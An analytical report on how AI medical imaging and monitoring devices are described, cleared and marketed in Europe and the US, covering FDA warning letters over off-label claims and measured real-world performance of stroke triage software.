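A hospital that doubts a claim can look up the indications statement, which the FDA publishes with the clearance. In Europe, makers rarely publish the equivalent document, the intended use statement. For *How AI should be used in radiology* (2024), van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues asked companies for the intended use statements of 203 AI products on sale in Europe. The makers of 46 products did not respond. After removing duplicates and discontinued products, the researchers analysed 139 statements.

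They checked each statement for six items drawn from international standards: the medical condition, the body part, the patients, the users, the setting, and how the product works. They counted an item as present even if it was unclear. Even so, only 7 of the 139 statements contained all six, and 78 contained three or fewer. Most statements named the body part (115) and explained how the product works (116), but only 29 specified the patients and 24 the setting. One of the weakest described the product only as "artificial intelligence software for prioritization of radiographs and emphasis of abnormalities". A radiologist could not learn from this which body part the software is for or whether it is suitable for children.

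The European Union has replaced its older device rules with a stricter regulation, but the change made only a modest difference. Among moderate-risk (class IIa) products, 8 of the 23 certified under the new regulation specified the patients, compared with 11 of the 55 certified under the old rules.

Fifty-six statements contained disclaimers, and in 13 of these the researchers judged that the disclaimer contradicted the product's own claims. For example, the maker of one chest X-ray program claimed that the program lists suspected findings and shows where they are, but added that it is "not intended to be used as a diagnostic device".

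Some of the 13 contradictions are debatable. The researchers counted the phrase "not for diagnostic use" as a possible conflict even when the software claimed only to help with triage. Under the American classification, triage software is not supposed to diagnose, and a maker that leaves the phrase out may be implying too much. The statements also came from the companies, and some may have sent a shortened version. The study gives a good indication of what a European customer would receive on asking, but not of what regulators had on file. Its results may not carry over to the United States, where the FDA reviews the wording of every indications statement.

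Company websites do not fill the gaps. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) examined 14 radiology products in a higher European risk class, using the makers' websites, scientific articles co-written by the companies, and public databases. It scored each product on 55 questions about its purpose, development, testing and limits. The median score was 29.1 percent, and the highest was 60.9 percent. Every company disclosed something about the software's inputs and outputs, but only four gave any information about limits for particular demographic groups, and only six about the medical settings where the product had or had not been validated. One researcher did the scoring and spent at most ten minutes on each company's site, so the study probably missed some documents, as a busy hospital manager probably would.

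American buyers can also read the 510(k) summary. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public decision summaries of all 691 devices on the FDA's AI list as of late July 2023. Of these summaries, 323 (46.7 percent) gave no study design and 368 (53.3 percent) gave no sample size. Only 31 gave the demographics of the people tested, and only 60 included a check on whether the device works equally well for different groups.

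The summaries also often lacked basic measures of accuracy. Only 166 (24 percent) gave the device's sensitivity, the proportion of real cases it catches, and 152 (22 percent) gave its specificity, the proportion of people without the condition whom it correctly does not flag. Lin and colleagues counted measurement tools and scanners along with detection software, and sensitivity means little for a program that outlines an organ. The missing descriptions of patients are harder to justify. A hospital considering the hypothetical clot program would want to know both measures and what kind of patients it was tested on. If the company had tested the program only on outpatients, the results might not hold in intensive care, where patients often have several lung problems at once.

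Six of the 691 devices, or 0.9 percent, were supported by a randomised trial. Lin and colleagues reported 1.6 percent, which is the share of the 368 devices whose summaries described a study design.

Of the devices that the FDA cleared from 2021 onwards, 19.3 percent had summaries that compared demographic groups, up from 2.5 percent of earlier devices. But the share with a related peer-reviewed article fell from 43.7 to 31.9 percent, perhaps partly because researchers had had less time to publish on the newer devices.

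In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (August 2026), Salih, Díaz and colleagues searched 1,105 FDA summaries, covering a later period from 2021 to 2025, for evidence on six principles of trustworthy AI proposed by an international group of researchers. Two of these relate directly to a device's cleared scope. To meet "fairness", a summary had to include results for subgroups of patients or some other check for bias, which helps a buyer judge whom the device suits. To meet "usability", it had to include some account of how clinicians work with the software, such as user testing, which helps a buyer judge how much human review the device needs.

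The researchers report that 24.7 percent of summaries offered no evidence on any of the six principles, but this understates the gap because they had already excluded 586 of the 1,105 summaries for lacking relevant evidence. Adding the 128 of the remaining 519 that had none brings the total to 714 of 1,105, or about 65 percent. Among the 519, the proportion with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8 percent in 2021 to 33.5 percent in 2025, while the proportion with evidence on usability fell from 36.2 to 16.2 percent. Buyers were therefore learning less about how doctors are supposed to use these products while the number of products was growing quickly.

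Companies may have done tests that their summaries leave out. The FDA does not require them to report on the principles that Salih and colleagues chose, and a submission can be much more thorough than its summary. Hospitals cannot read the submission, but they can ask the company for the device's labelling, which typically includes a summary of the testing done before clearance, according to Delfino and colleagues.

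Thin summaries may also be a warning sign. In a study of 903 devices, Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found that devices with missing information on their clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. This is only an association. Companies that document their products badly may also build them badly, or information may be missing more often for types of device that are recalled more often.

Adam Flanders, a radiologist in Philadelphia and co-author of the "Nearly One-Fifth" comment, told Orenstein that he did not believe companies deliberately make outlandish claims. He pointed out that the FDA does not test devices itself and relies mainly on the company's data. He advised radiologists to question the sales staff, talk to other users and try the software on their own scans. These steps can help show whether a product works locally, but a trial does not reveal whether a use is within the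 clearance. A program could perform well on children's scans and still not be cleared for use in children. To check the clearance, the buyer has to compare the salesperson's claims with the indications statement.

Flanders and Shih also wanted the FDA to adopt a structured application format with a controlled vocabulary for AI devices. This would make it much easier to compare marketing claims with clearances. For example, if every indications statement had a separate field for patients, a blank field would be obvious.

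### How to measure off-label claims directly

Gomez and colleagues directly compared clinics' advertising with the FDA indications for two devices that do not use AI. One is a laser for resurfacing skin, and the other uses helium plasma to heat and tighten it. They took the indications from FDA records, then examined the first 100 clinic websites that a Google search returned for each device. Two researchers independently recorded every advertised use, and a third settled disagreements.

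The researchers reported that 103 of the 200 websites (51.5 percent) made at least one off-label claim. This appears to be a mistake, because their tables show 103 websites with no off-label claims and 97 with one or more. The claim totals confirm the tables. Among the helium plasma sites, 25 made one off-label claim, 22 made two, five made three and four made four, which adds up to the 100 claims the researchers counted for that device. The correct figure is therefore 97 of 200 (48.5 percent), made up of 56 of the 100 helium plasma sites and 41 of the 100 laser sites. The error also reversed one of their conclusions. They described dermatologists as the most likely to advertise off-label uses, at 82.4 percent, but according to their tables only 3 of the 17 dermatology sites did so, the lowest rate of any group.

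The rate is not a guide to AI software, because the advertisers were clinics selling cosmetic treatments to the public, not manufacturers selling to hospitals. Gomez and colleagues also counted every departure from the indications, however small. The laser's indications include acne scars but not burn scars, so they recorded "burn scars" as off-label, though they acknowledged that a regulator might not consider the difference significant.

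The method is still a good model, but no published study appears to have applied it to AI devices. Van Leeuwen and colleagues called for research of this kind in 2024.

A study of AI devices could sample from the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list. About 365 entries chosen at random would be enough to estimate a rate near 12.6 percent to within three percentage points. The researchers would need to group entries for the same product and compare each product's marketing with its most recent clearance. They should also include some software from outside the list, or they would miss the kind of device that Clark and colleagues called discrepant.

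They would then need to collect dated copies of the company's web pages, brochures, press releases and conference videos. For material available only by requesting a demonstration, they could ask hospitals to share what salespeople had sent or shown them. They should leave out pages meant for customers abroad, because a company may have European permission for a use that the FDA has not cleared. They should also record research articles separately from promotion, because the FDA gives companies more freedom to share the articles.

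Two people, at least one of whom knows device law, should then judge each claim independently, and the study should report how often they agreed. They would compare each claim with every dimension of the cleared scope, as in this example for the hypothetical clot program.

| Dimension | What the clearance covers | A claim that goes beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Flagging suspected clots so that a radiologist opens the scan sooner | "Rules out clots" |
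| Patients | Adults | "For patients of every age" |
| Inputs | Chest CT scans | "Now works on chest X-rays" |
| Users | Radiologists | "Gives emergency doctors the answer" |
| Setting | Not stated | Cannot be judged |
| Human review | A radiologist reads every scan in full | "Skip the normal scans" |

The row for setting is included because indications statements often have gaps, and judges who could answer only yes or no would have to guess. They need a third answer for claims that the clearance is too vague to settle. The proportion of claims given that answer would also be useful to report, because hospitals face the same uncertainty.

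The judges would also need a rule for how large a departure has to be to count. The study should apply the FDA's own test, which is whether a claim would require a new 510(k), and report smaller departures separately. The researchers could check the judges' accuracy by mixing in advertisements that the FDA has already cited in warning letters, without telling the judges which ones. If the judges failed to flag many of these, the study's rate of departures would be too low.

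Whether a device uses AI should be assessed and reported separately. A company that advertises AI the FDA never reviewed and a company that advertises an uncleared use may both be breaking the rules. Hospitals would ask the first company what has changed in the software, but they would stop using the second company's device for the uncleared purpose until they had seen evidence.

Even a careful study of this kind would miss most untested claims about imaging devices with whole-body indications. Hardly any claim about such a device could go beyond its clearance, so the judges would have to record even an untested one as within scope. To catch these claims, the researchers would also have to check whether the public summary contains any evidence for each one, and many summaries would have too little detail to tell.

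## What has the FDA done about claims beyond clearance?

When a company advertises a device beyond what the FDA cleared, the agency's usual public response is a warning letter, though it has sent very few to makers of AI devices. A warning letter sets out what the FDA believes the company did wrong and gives it 15 business days to reply. The letter is an allegation, not a court ruling, and the company can dispute it. The FDA publishes its warning letters with some details blacked out, and usually publishes a close-out letter once it is satisfied with the company's corrections.

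### RadLogics and the "Virtual Resident"

The clearest case of uncleared claims about a cleared AI product dates from 2018. RadLogics sold AlphaPoint, a program for viewing and analysing chest CT scans. The FDA had cleared it to outline structures and measure tissue density, which helps distinguish air, fluid, fat and bone. Its indications excluded the primary interpretation of scans.

RadLogics advertised the program as a "Virtual Resident", a software version of the trainee doctor who drafts preliminary reports for a senior radiologist. According to the FDA's warning letter, *RadLogics, Inc. MARCS-CMS 515599* (2018), the company promised on its website that the software would find and describe lung nodules and other abnormalities before the radiologist started reading the scan. A three-minute video showed the software marking nodules, at one point with the caption "Additional Nodule!",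 and ended by comparing reading times of 12 minutes 30 seconds without the software and 9 minutes 30 seconds with it.

The FDA concluded that RadLogics was selling computer-aided detection, a major change in intended use that needed a new 510(k). The company had provided no evidence for detection claims, either in its original submission or since, and the FDA knew of no published study that could support them. It was therefore unknown how many nodules the software missed or marked by mistake. A missed nodule can delay a diagnosis of lung cancer, and a false detection can lead to a biopsy or surgery. The FDA thought the advertising made both errors more dangerous because it presented the software as a replacement for the doctor's first look. The three minutes saved would have come largely from the search for abnormalities, a task on which the software had not been tested.

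The FDA had raised these problems with RadLogics in a call on 14 April 2016, two years before the warning letter. The company accepted that the software was not cleared for the advertised uses and agreed that it needed a new 510(k). It took down its website and videos, but later restored the website with the same claims, posted an updated video and issued a press release comparing the product to a medical resident. The FDA sent the warning letter on 5 April 2018 and closed the case on 29 October 2019. The agency wrote in its closing letter that the company appeared to have addressed the violations but did not explain how, so a hospital could not tell from that letter whether RadLogics had dropped the claims or obtained a clearance to support them.

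### iRhythm and the "high-risk" patients

iRhythm's Zio AT is a patch that a patient wears for up to two weeks. It records the heart's electrical activity and transmits suspicious episodes while the patient is wearing it. The company's deep-learning software analyses them, and the doctor receives reports. The FDA had cleared the system for adults with no symptoms or with passing ones, such as palpitations or dizziness. The indications excluded critical care patients.

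iRhythm's marketing described "near real-time monitoring" for "high-risk patients" and notifications sent "immediately". In the FDA's *iRhythm Technologies, Inc. MARCS-CMS 643474* (2023), the agency objected that these words described a new patient population. A high-risk patient may have an arrhythmia that kills within minutes, and the FDA had cleared the device for people who could wait longer for a report. iRhythm offered to delete "high-risk" and to write "near real time cardiac event monitoring" instead. The FDA rejected the new wording because it still implied that the device could raise the alarm in time to save someone.

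A limit on transmissions also made the claim worse. The device could send only 100 episodes that the patient reported by hand and 500 that the software detected. After that it stopped sending data for review, and the doctor learned of later episodes only from the final report. Five hundred episodes over two weeks is about 36 a day. Patients with frequent arrhythmias are the most likely to reach the limit early, and they probably include many of the high-risk patients in the advertising.

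The labelling did not tell doctors about the limit. When a patient neared or reached it, a small alert appeared on reports, but it did not explain what it meant or what to do. iRhythm had received complaints about lost transmissions since at least 2019, and FDA inspectors who reviewed them in 2022 found two deaths, along with serious arrhythmias that had not reached the doctor. The FDA did not say that the limit caused the deaths. iRhythm argued that the limit was a design feature, not a defect. The FDA answered that the design assumed patients would rarely reach the limit, and they were reaching it more often than expected.

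The inspectors also found that iRhythm had changed the product without a new 510(k). In September 2019 the company adjusted an algorithm "based on available data" and judged that the change would not significantly affect any clinical outcome. The FDA replied that a change to detection could cause the device to miss arrhythmias, and that only clinical data could show whether it was still as accurate. The exact change is redacted, but the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, in *A note too far* (2026), infers that the company tuned a threshold and did not retrain the model.

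The Zio AT stayed on sale throughout. iRhythm (2024) announced on 21 October 2024 that the FDA had cleared design changes the company had made by letter to file. Nine days later, it announced a second clearance, for design and labelling changes that responded to the warning letter. The indications still exclude critical care patients, and the contraindications rule out anyone with a known history of life-threatening arrhythmias. Neither clearance therefore covered the patients iRhythm had advertised to. The company still uses the term "mobile cardiac telemetry", which the FDA had said implied use in high-risk patients, but now adds that the service is for non-critical care.

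After the letter, FDA inspectors visited iRhythm again in July 2024 and left a new list of observations. BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'Irhythm Technologies Inc.'* describes a disagreement over whether iRhythm should have reported skin irritation as an adverse event. According to MedTech Dive, the company also postponed the FDA submission for its next monitor.

### Nihon Kohden and "device-agnostic" software

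The FDA's most recent case is about which devices supply data to NetKonnect, software from Nihon Kohden Digital Health Solutions that displays patients' vital signs and detects abnormal heart rhythms. The FDA cleared the current version in July 2022 to take data only from Nihon Kohden's own devices. The company then claimed "device-agnostic compatibility" in its labelling. Managers told an inspector in February 2026 that this meant the software would run on any ordinary computer and accept data from other manufacturers' equipment.

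In *Nihon Kohden Digital Health Solutions, LLC MARCS-CMS 727803* (2026), a letter dated 12 June, the FDA objected to the second meaning. Nobody had validated the software with other makers' monitors, and a poor connection could produce wrong vital signs or interrupt monitoring. The FDA called the claim a major change in intended use, although the disease, patients and task had not changed. The letter does not mention AI, but its reasoning would apply directly to an image-analysis program advertised as working with any scanner.

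Nihon Kohden had also added a function for silencing alarms in October 2022, three months after the clearance. It followed the FDA's flowchart, answered that the function did not change how the user controls the device, and wrote a letter to file. The FDA disagreed with that answer because a user could accidentally silence an alarm for a life-threatening condition. RadLogics had conceded that it needed a new submission, whereas Nihon Kohden had apparently done the analysis in good faith and, in the FDA's view, got it wrong.

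### Products that were never cleared

Exer Labs and SeniorLife Technologies had no FDA clearance for their products. Each company registered its product as "measuring exercise equipment", a device type for rehabilitation that the FDA exempts from 510(k) review. A product keeps the exemption only if its intended use stays within the type, which covers tasks such as measuring how far a joint moves. The FDA sees no performance data for an exempt product before it goes on sale, so the evidence for a diagnostic claim may never have been checked by anyone outside the company.

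Exer Labs advertised "Clinical AI" on its website for clinicians to diagnose and treat muscle and joint disorders, and to screen people with Parkinson's disease, tuberculosis and cerebral palsy. In its 2025 letter, *Exer Labs, Inc. MARCS-CMS 699218*, the FDA explained that analysing a patient's data to diagnose a particular disorder is a different use from measuring exercise. Its inspector also found that the company had no procedures for controlling the product's design, handling complaints or training staff. The product was still listed with the FDA as exempt after the letter, according to Hogan Lovells' *Complying with FDA GMP rules for AI-enabled diagnostic devices*. Companies submit those listings themselves, so the entry did not show whether the FDA accepted the claims.

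SeniorLife's app used AI to assess older people's walking and balance, and offered a five-minute eye-movement test on an iPad for early signs of Alzheimer's disease. The company called the result a "pre-diagnosis". In *SeniorLife Technologies, Inc. MARCS-CMS 707021* (2025), the FDA treated this as diagnosis, using nearly the same reasoning as it had for Exer Labs. Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2025) also notes the similarity. SeniorLife's app store pages carried the FDA's logo and the words "FDA Approved", and its website claimed "FDA Certified", but the FDA had neither approved nor certified the app. Families choosing software for an elderly relative might well have relied on those words more than on any description of the test.

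### WHOOP and the limits of "wellness"

WHOOP, which sells a screenless fitness band, disputed whether its product was a medical device. In May 2025 it launched Blood Pressure Insights without FDA authorisation. The feature estimates a user's blood pressure each day with an optical sensor, after calibration with an ordinary cuff. The company trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members, according to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*.

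WHOOP told the FDA that it did not intend its blood pressure feature to diagnose anything. It relied on the exclusion that Congress created in 2016 for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. In *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (July 2025), the FDA replied that a blood pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the company calls it. The app also showed users whether their reading was in the target range on a gauge coloured green, yellow and orange. WHOOP's disclaimers did not change the FDA's mind, partly because the agency had evidence that people with high blood pressure were using the feature to monitor it.

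The FDA also considered the feature too risky for its general wellness policy, under which it leaves low-risk products alone. It said a falsely low estimate could reassure a user who has high blood pressure. If the user then had a high reading at the doctor's office, the doctor might see the normal readings from home and attribute the high one to nerves. The patient would go without treatment and might eventually have a stroke or heart attack.

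WHOOP's chief executive, Will Ahmed, called the letter "regulatory overreach". Fitt Insider's *WHOOP, FDA Clash Over Wellness Wearables* (2025) reports that he pointed out that the FDA allows wellness products to track heart rate and breathing. Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported in August that the company would not disable the feature. *Blood Pressure Rising*, an FDA Law Blog post by Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025), called the agency's approach aggressive and noted that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had told Congress weeks before that he wanted all Americans to use wearables.

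Ahmed had a point that "inherently associated" could cover many fitness trackers, since a persistently fast pulse can also be a sign of disease. But the FDA had long reviewed blood pressure monitors as medical devices even when their labelling did not mention high blood pressure, and it would have been odd to exempt one because it came in a fitness band.

On 6 January 2026, the FDA updated its general wellness guidance, six months after telling WHOOP that estimating blood pressure "is not a low-risk function". According to SGB Media, the FDA's new position is that blood pressure measurement need not be regulated as a medical device if it is solely for wellness. WHOOP also modified the feature and its labelling, and the FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026 with *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026).

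SGB Media called the closure a win for WHOOP, while Reuter (2026), in *FDA drops Whoop warning letter over blood pressure feature*, emphasised that the company had made changes to meet the FDA's requirements. Both descriptions are fair, but the closure did not settle the legal argument. The FDA wrote only that it does not intend to enforce device requirements against the modified feature. Under the guidance, it declines to examine whether low-risk wellness products are devices, so it did not concede that WHOOP had been right. It could also revise the guidance again.

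The same kind of estimate from AI software may or may not need FDA review, depending on how the company presents it. When the FDA closed the WHOOP case, it cited no new evidence about the accuracy of cuffless estimates. It had warned about the consequences of an error but had not challenged WHOOP's accuracy.

### How many letters the FDA has sent

The most detailed count comes from Innolitics, which advises companies on FDA submissions and so has an interest in making the risk look real. It collected all 3,621 warning letters in the FDA's online database, covering roughly 2021 to mid-2026, and used AI to classify them. It does not report how often the classification was wrong. Three other reviews offer a partial check.

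| Review | Period | Letters counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innolitics | About 2021 to mid-2026 | Concerning medical devices | 263 |
| Innolitics | Same | Changes or claims beyond an existing clearance or approval | 64 |
| Innolitics | Same | Those of the 64 that involved software | 14 |
| Innolitics | Same | Explicitly about AI software | 3 |
| Fitzgerald | 2025 | Concerning medical devices | 54 |
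| Fitzgerald | 2025 | Mainly about an authorisation that did not cover the current device or labelling | 7 |
| King & Spalding | 2025 | Claims beyond an existing authorisation | 7 |
| Covington | April to June 2026 | Concerning medical devices | 12 |
| Covington | Same | New intended uses without clearance or approval | 5 |

Innolitics' total of 263 device letters, about 48 a year, looks right. Fitzgerald (2026), in *US FDA CDRH Warning Letters*, a review for the consultancy Emergo by UL, found 54 in 2025 and 43 in 2024. Her 2025 total includes 12 letters about unregistered breast binders, which have nothing to do with software.

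The figure of 64 is less certain, because reviewers classify the letters differently. Innolitics' yearly figures imply about 15 such letters in 2025, while King & Spalding's *2025 Device Marketing Enforcement Letters* lists ten companies that made claims or design changes beyond an existing authorisation. The counts differ partly because Innolitics includes two companies, Uscom and Technological Medical Advancements, that King & Spalding puts in other categories. Fitzgerald's count is lower still because she assigned each letter to a single main issue. Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026) is consistent with the higher figures. It reports six letters in one quarter about modifications that allegedly needed a new 510(k), some of which are probably also among the five about new intended uses.

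Few of the 14 software cases resemble a company overselling a diagnostic algorithm. Most concern changes to code in physical devices such as infusion pumps and dialysis machines. Marketing alone caused the problem in only three. Red Oak Instruments promoted a grip-strength meter for concussion screening, RightEye an eye tracker for diagnosing neurological disorders, and ZYTO Technologies a skin sensor for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease and HIV. None of King & Spalding's seven letters about claims beyond an authorisation went to a maker of AI diagnostic software; the products included wound gels, sutures and dental implants.

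The count of three AI letters is probably too low if it is meant to cover every AI device, because it seems to include only letters in which the FDA used the term. iRhythm is not among the three because the FDA referred only to an "algorithm", although the company describes the Zio AT's software as deep learning. RadLogics is missing because its letter predates the period covered. Innolitics does not name the three companies but says that none of their products had been cleared, which fits Exer Labs and SeniorLife. Innolitics also found no FDA letter to a company for retraining a cleared AI model under a letter to file.

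### Few violations or few inspections?

The FDA lists 1,614 AI authorisations but has sent only a handful of letters about claims for such products, perhaps because most makers keep to their clearances. They have good reason to, since they return to the FDA for a new clearance whenever they make a significant update, and a public warning letter may make it harder to sell to hospitals. The FDA can also check a company's website without an inspection. It built its cases against RadLogics and WHOOP mainly from what the companies had published and told it.

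But the known cases took a long time to surface. Nihon Kohden's alarm function had been in use for 40 months when an inspector looked at the file. iRhythm's algorithm change was almost three years old. RadLogics had already admitted the problem in a private call, and if it had left its website down, there would probably be no public record that the FDA had objected. Such private contact seems common. The FDA had previously raised related concerns with 7 of the 19 companies in King & Spalding's table, excluding the letters about breast binders. Other companies presumably corrected themselves after the first contact and never received a letter.

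The yearly figures also seem to reflect the FDA's activity at least as much as companies' behaviour. Innolitics found 2 letters about changes or claims beyond a clearance in 2021 and 16 in 2023. Companies are unlikely to have become eight times worse in two years, but the FDA was resuming inspections after cutting them back sharply during the pandemic. Some of the rise may also have come from compliance programmes weakening during the pandemic, as BioWorld suggested in June 2023.

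More inspections have not so far led to more letters of this type. Reed Smith's *FDA inspections in 2025* reports that the FDA carried out 694 more inspections in the 2025 fiscal year than in the year before, though this covers all products, including food and drugs. Hogan Lovells' *FDA medical device inspections in 2025* (2025) found that letters about device makers' quality systems also increased. But Fitzgerald classed only 8 letters as mainly about insufficient authorisation in 2023, 9 in 2024 and 7 in 2025. Either the additional inspections found few such problems, or they covered factories and complaint files instead of advertisements.

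The number of warning letters cannot be used to estimate how common claims beyond clearance are. Suppose iRhythm and Nihon Kohden are the only companies the FDA has publicly caught since 2021. If they were the only two that broke the rules, the FDA caught everyone. If one in twenty of the 1,614 authorisations, or about 80, belonged to a product with a claim beyond its clearance, it missed nearly all of them. The delays make it likely that the FDA misses a good deal, so a hospital should not treat the absence of a warning letter as a sign that a company's claims are within its clearance.

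### Other agencies and investors

iRhythm is also the subject of a long Justice Department investigation, which began before the FDA's letter. According to the company's annual filing of February 2026, *Commitments and Contingencies*, a grand jury subpoena in March 2021 asked about its communications with the FDA. More subpoenas followed in September 2021 and April 2023. The department went to court in 2024 for documents that iRhythm says are legally privileged, and an appeals court put the order to hand some of them over on hold while it considers the case. In December 2025 the department also demanded information about claims for reimbursement for the Zio AT. The filing does not mention any charges.

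Investors have so far obtained more money than any regulator. They sued iRhythm over its statements about the Zio AT's data transmission speed, accuracy and suitability for high-risk patients. The company denies wrongdoing but agreed to pay $45 million. It argues, among other things, that it had publicly disclosed the transmission limits by November 2022, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of (I) Pendency of Class Action and Proposed Settlement*. The judge preliminarily approved the settlement in July 2026 and scheduled a final hearing for 5 November.

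Consumer protection agencies can act against a false claim whether or not the product is a medical device. The Federal Trade Commission did so in 2015 against marketers of MelApp and Mole Detective, phone apps advertised as assessing melanoma risk from a photograph. In 2016 it brought a case over Instant Blood Pressure, an app which its maker had advertised as being as accurate as a cuff. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose generative AI summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces denied the state's allegation that it had exaggerated the software's accuracy. The settlement included no fine but required Pieces to explain how it calculated any accuracy figures it advertised.

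## How are cleared devices used outside their indications, and how well do they then work?

Doctors can use a device outside its cleared scope without altering the software or breaking the law. They may draw conclusions from its output that the FDA did not review, or use it on patients unlike those in the maker's tests. Researchers have measured how well AI devices work in both situations, mostly in studies of stroke software and of children.

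### Stroke software and the missing alert

A large vessel occlusion is a blockage in one of the main arteries of the brain, and a common cause of stroke. Brain tissue beyond the blockage soon starts to die. Doctors can often save some of it by threading a thin tube through the arteries and pulling the clot out, but many hospitals cannot do this and must transfer the patient to one that can.

When someone arrives with a drooping face or a weak arm, the emergency team calls a "code stroke". Technicians take a CT scan to look for bleeding, and often a CT angiogram, in which an injected dye makes the arteries visible. The angiogram goes to both the radiologist's queue and the triage software. If the software detects a suspected blockage, it marks the scan as urgent and typically sends an alert to the stroke team's phones. Otherwise it sends no alert. The radiologist should read the scan in either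 case, and the team should base treatment decisions on that reading.

An alert often arrives before the radiologist's report. After a year of working this way, a team expects an alert when there is a clot, and may start to treat the absence of one as a negative result. The software can then become a diagnostic test without anyone deciding to use it as one. For example, a neurologist might move on to another patient, or a small hospital might delay calling for a transfer, because no alert came.

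In *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, a letter to health care providers dated 11 April 2022, the FDA warned that doctors might not know what this software is for. It reminded them that the software cannot rule out a blockage, that a radiologist must still interpret the scans it does not flag, and that some products do not cover every artery in the brain. It said misuse could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death. The FDA cited "information from real-world use" but did not say how many doctors had misunderstood or whether any patients had been harmed. In July 2023 it added a newly published study to the letter but left its advice unchanged.

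In *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer-Aided Triage*, Kunst and colleagues (2023) examined two FDA-cleared products, each at a different stroke centre. They went back through 704 consecutive code-stroke angiograms at hospital A and 642 at hospital B, compared the software's result with the original radiology report, and recorded which artery was blocked. The internal carotid artery carries blood from the neck into the skull, where it feeds the middle cerebral artery. Doctors call the first stretch of the middle cerebral artery M1 and the branches after it M2.

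The software's sensitivity fell as the researchers counted more arteries.

| Blockages counted | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's own figure | 97% | 87.8% |
| Internal carotid and M1 | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| Internal carotid, M1 and M2 | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| All the proximal (larger) arteries studied | 59.9% | 59.4% |

The American College of Radiology (2023), summarising the paper, described sensitivity in the largest arteries as similar to what the makers reported. That is fair for hospital B, but at hospital A sensitivity was almost 12 points lower than the maker reported. The maker of the product used at hospital A described it as assessing the internal carotid and middle cerebral arteries. The M2 branches are part of the middle cerebral artery, so a doctor could easily assume that the 97 percent applied to them. The maker of the product used at hospital B did not specify the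 arteries.

*AI software detection of large vessel occlusion stroke on CT angiography* (2023), a study of a single product, Viz LVO, found the same pattern. The software detected every blockage at the end of the internal carotid, 93 percent of those in M1 and 49 percent of those in M2, including only 28 percent of those in the more distant parts of M2.

Some of these misses may not be malfunctions, because the makers may not have designed or tested the software for the smaller arteries. But a clot in M2 can be treatable, and a stroke team waiting for an alert cannot tell that the software was not checking for clots there.

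The software also sometimes fails to produce a result, as Kunst and colleagues found for 79 scans at hospital A (11 percent) and 20 at hospital B (3 percent). A doctor who is only watching for an alert could mistake one of these scans for a negative one.

The true sensitivities may be somewhat lower than those in the table, because the researchers took the original radiology report as correct. A clot that both the radiologist and the software missed therefore did not count against the software.

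### What trusting a missing alert would cost

Suppose a hospital runs the software on 1,000 angiograms from suspected strokes, and 100 of them show a blockage in one of the larger arteries. At hospital A's sensitivity of 59.9 percent, the software flags 60 of the 100 and misses 40. Hospital A's specificity was 91.9 percent, which Kunst and colleagues measured for the internal carotid and M1 only, but it is close enough for a rough count. At that rate, the software wrongly flags 73 of the 900 clear scans and leaves 827 unflagged. The team gets 133 alerts and 867 scans without one.

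If radiologists still read every scan, they can also find the 40 unflagged blockages. Those patients wait their ordinary turn, or perhaps slightly longer because 133 flagged scans have moved ahead of theirs, 73 of them unnecessarily. The 60 patients whose blockages were flagged are seen sooner.

If doctors treat unflagged scans as clear, the hospital avoids reading 867 scans but misses 40 of the 100 blockages. With hospital B's figures, it misses 41. Even if all 100 blockages were in the largest arteries, where the software works best, it would miss 15 at hospital A's sensitivity and 9 at hospital B's.

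Practice is probably somewhere in between. Radiologists will almost always read the scan eventually, so the more likely harm is that the stroke team stands down and learns about the clot too late for treatment to help much.

Doctors would not easily learn from experience that this habit is dangerous. In the example, 827 of the 867 unflagged scans are clear, so a doctor who assumes an unflagged scan is clear is right about 95 percent of the time. The Viz LVO researchers counted a similar figure, the high negative predictive value, among the product's strengths. Such figures are high mainly because most patients scanned for a suspected stroke have no large blockage. A program that never flagged anything would be right on about 90 percent of these scans.

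*CATalyze-AI*, a prospective study in a network of stroke hospitals, gives some idea of how many treatable clots doctors could miss by trusting a low software score. Of 54 patients whose angiograms the software rated as unlikely to show a large blockage, 14 (26 percent) went on to have a clot removed. So did 20 of 69 patients (29 percent) with a low rating on a plain CT scan. These percentages would not apply to an average emergency department, because the patients were much more likely to need the procedure than ordinary code-stroke patients and some of their clots may have been in arteries the software doesn't cover. The doctors evidently did not treat a low rating as final. Introducing the software did not shorten the time taken to decide on a transfer.

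According to the review *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery*, triage systems send false alerts in up to 20 to 30 percent of cases, and doctors who receive too many may stop responding promptly. Slow responses delay treatment even when everyone understands what the software is for.

### What labels tell doctors about children

Using an adult device on a child can fall outside the device's cleared use, even if the doctor interprets the output correctly. The doctor often cannot tell whether this is the case, because the indications do not mention age.

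For *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (2026), Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues examined all 952 entries on the FDA's AI list as of November 2024. They used a language model to extract the indications statements, had people check the output, and sorted the statements by their wording on age.

| Wording about age | Entries | Share of 952 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 565 | 59.3% |
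| Adults only | 237 | 24.9% |
| All ages, or children in general terms | 102 | 10.7% |
| Specific ages under 18 | 42 | 4.4% |

Four entries with no available statement make up most of the remainder. Of the 272 devices the researchers counted with specific adult ages, 35 also covered children and appear only in the last row of the table.

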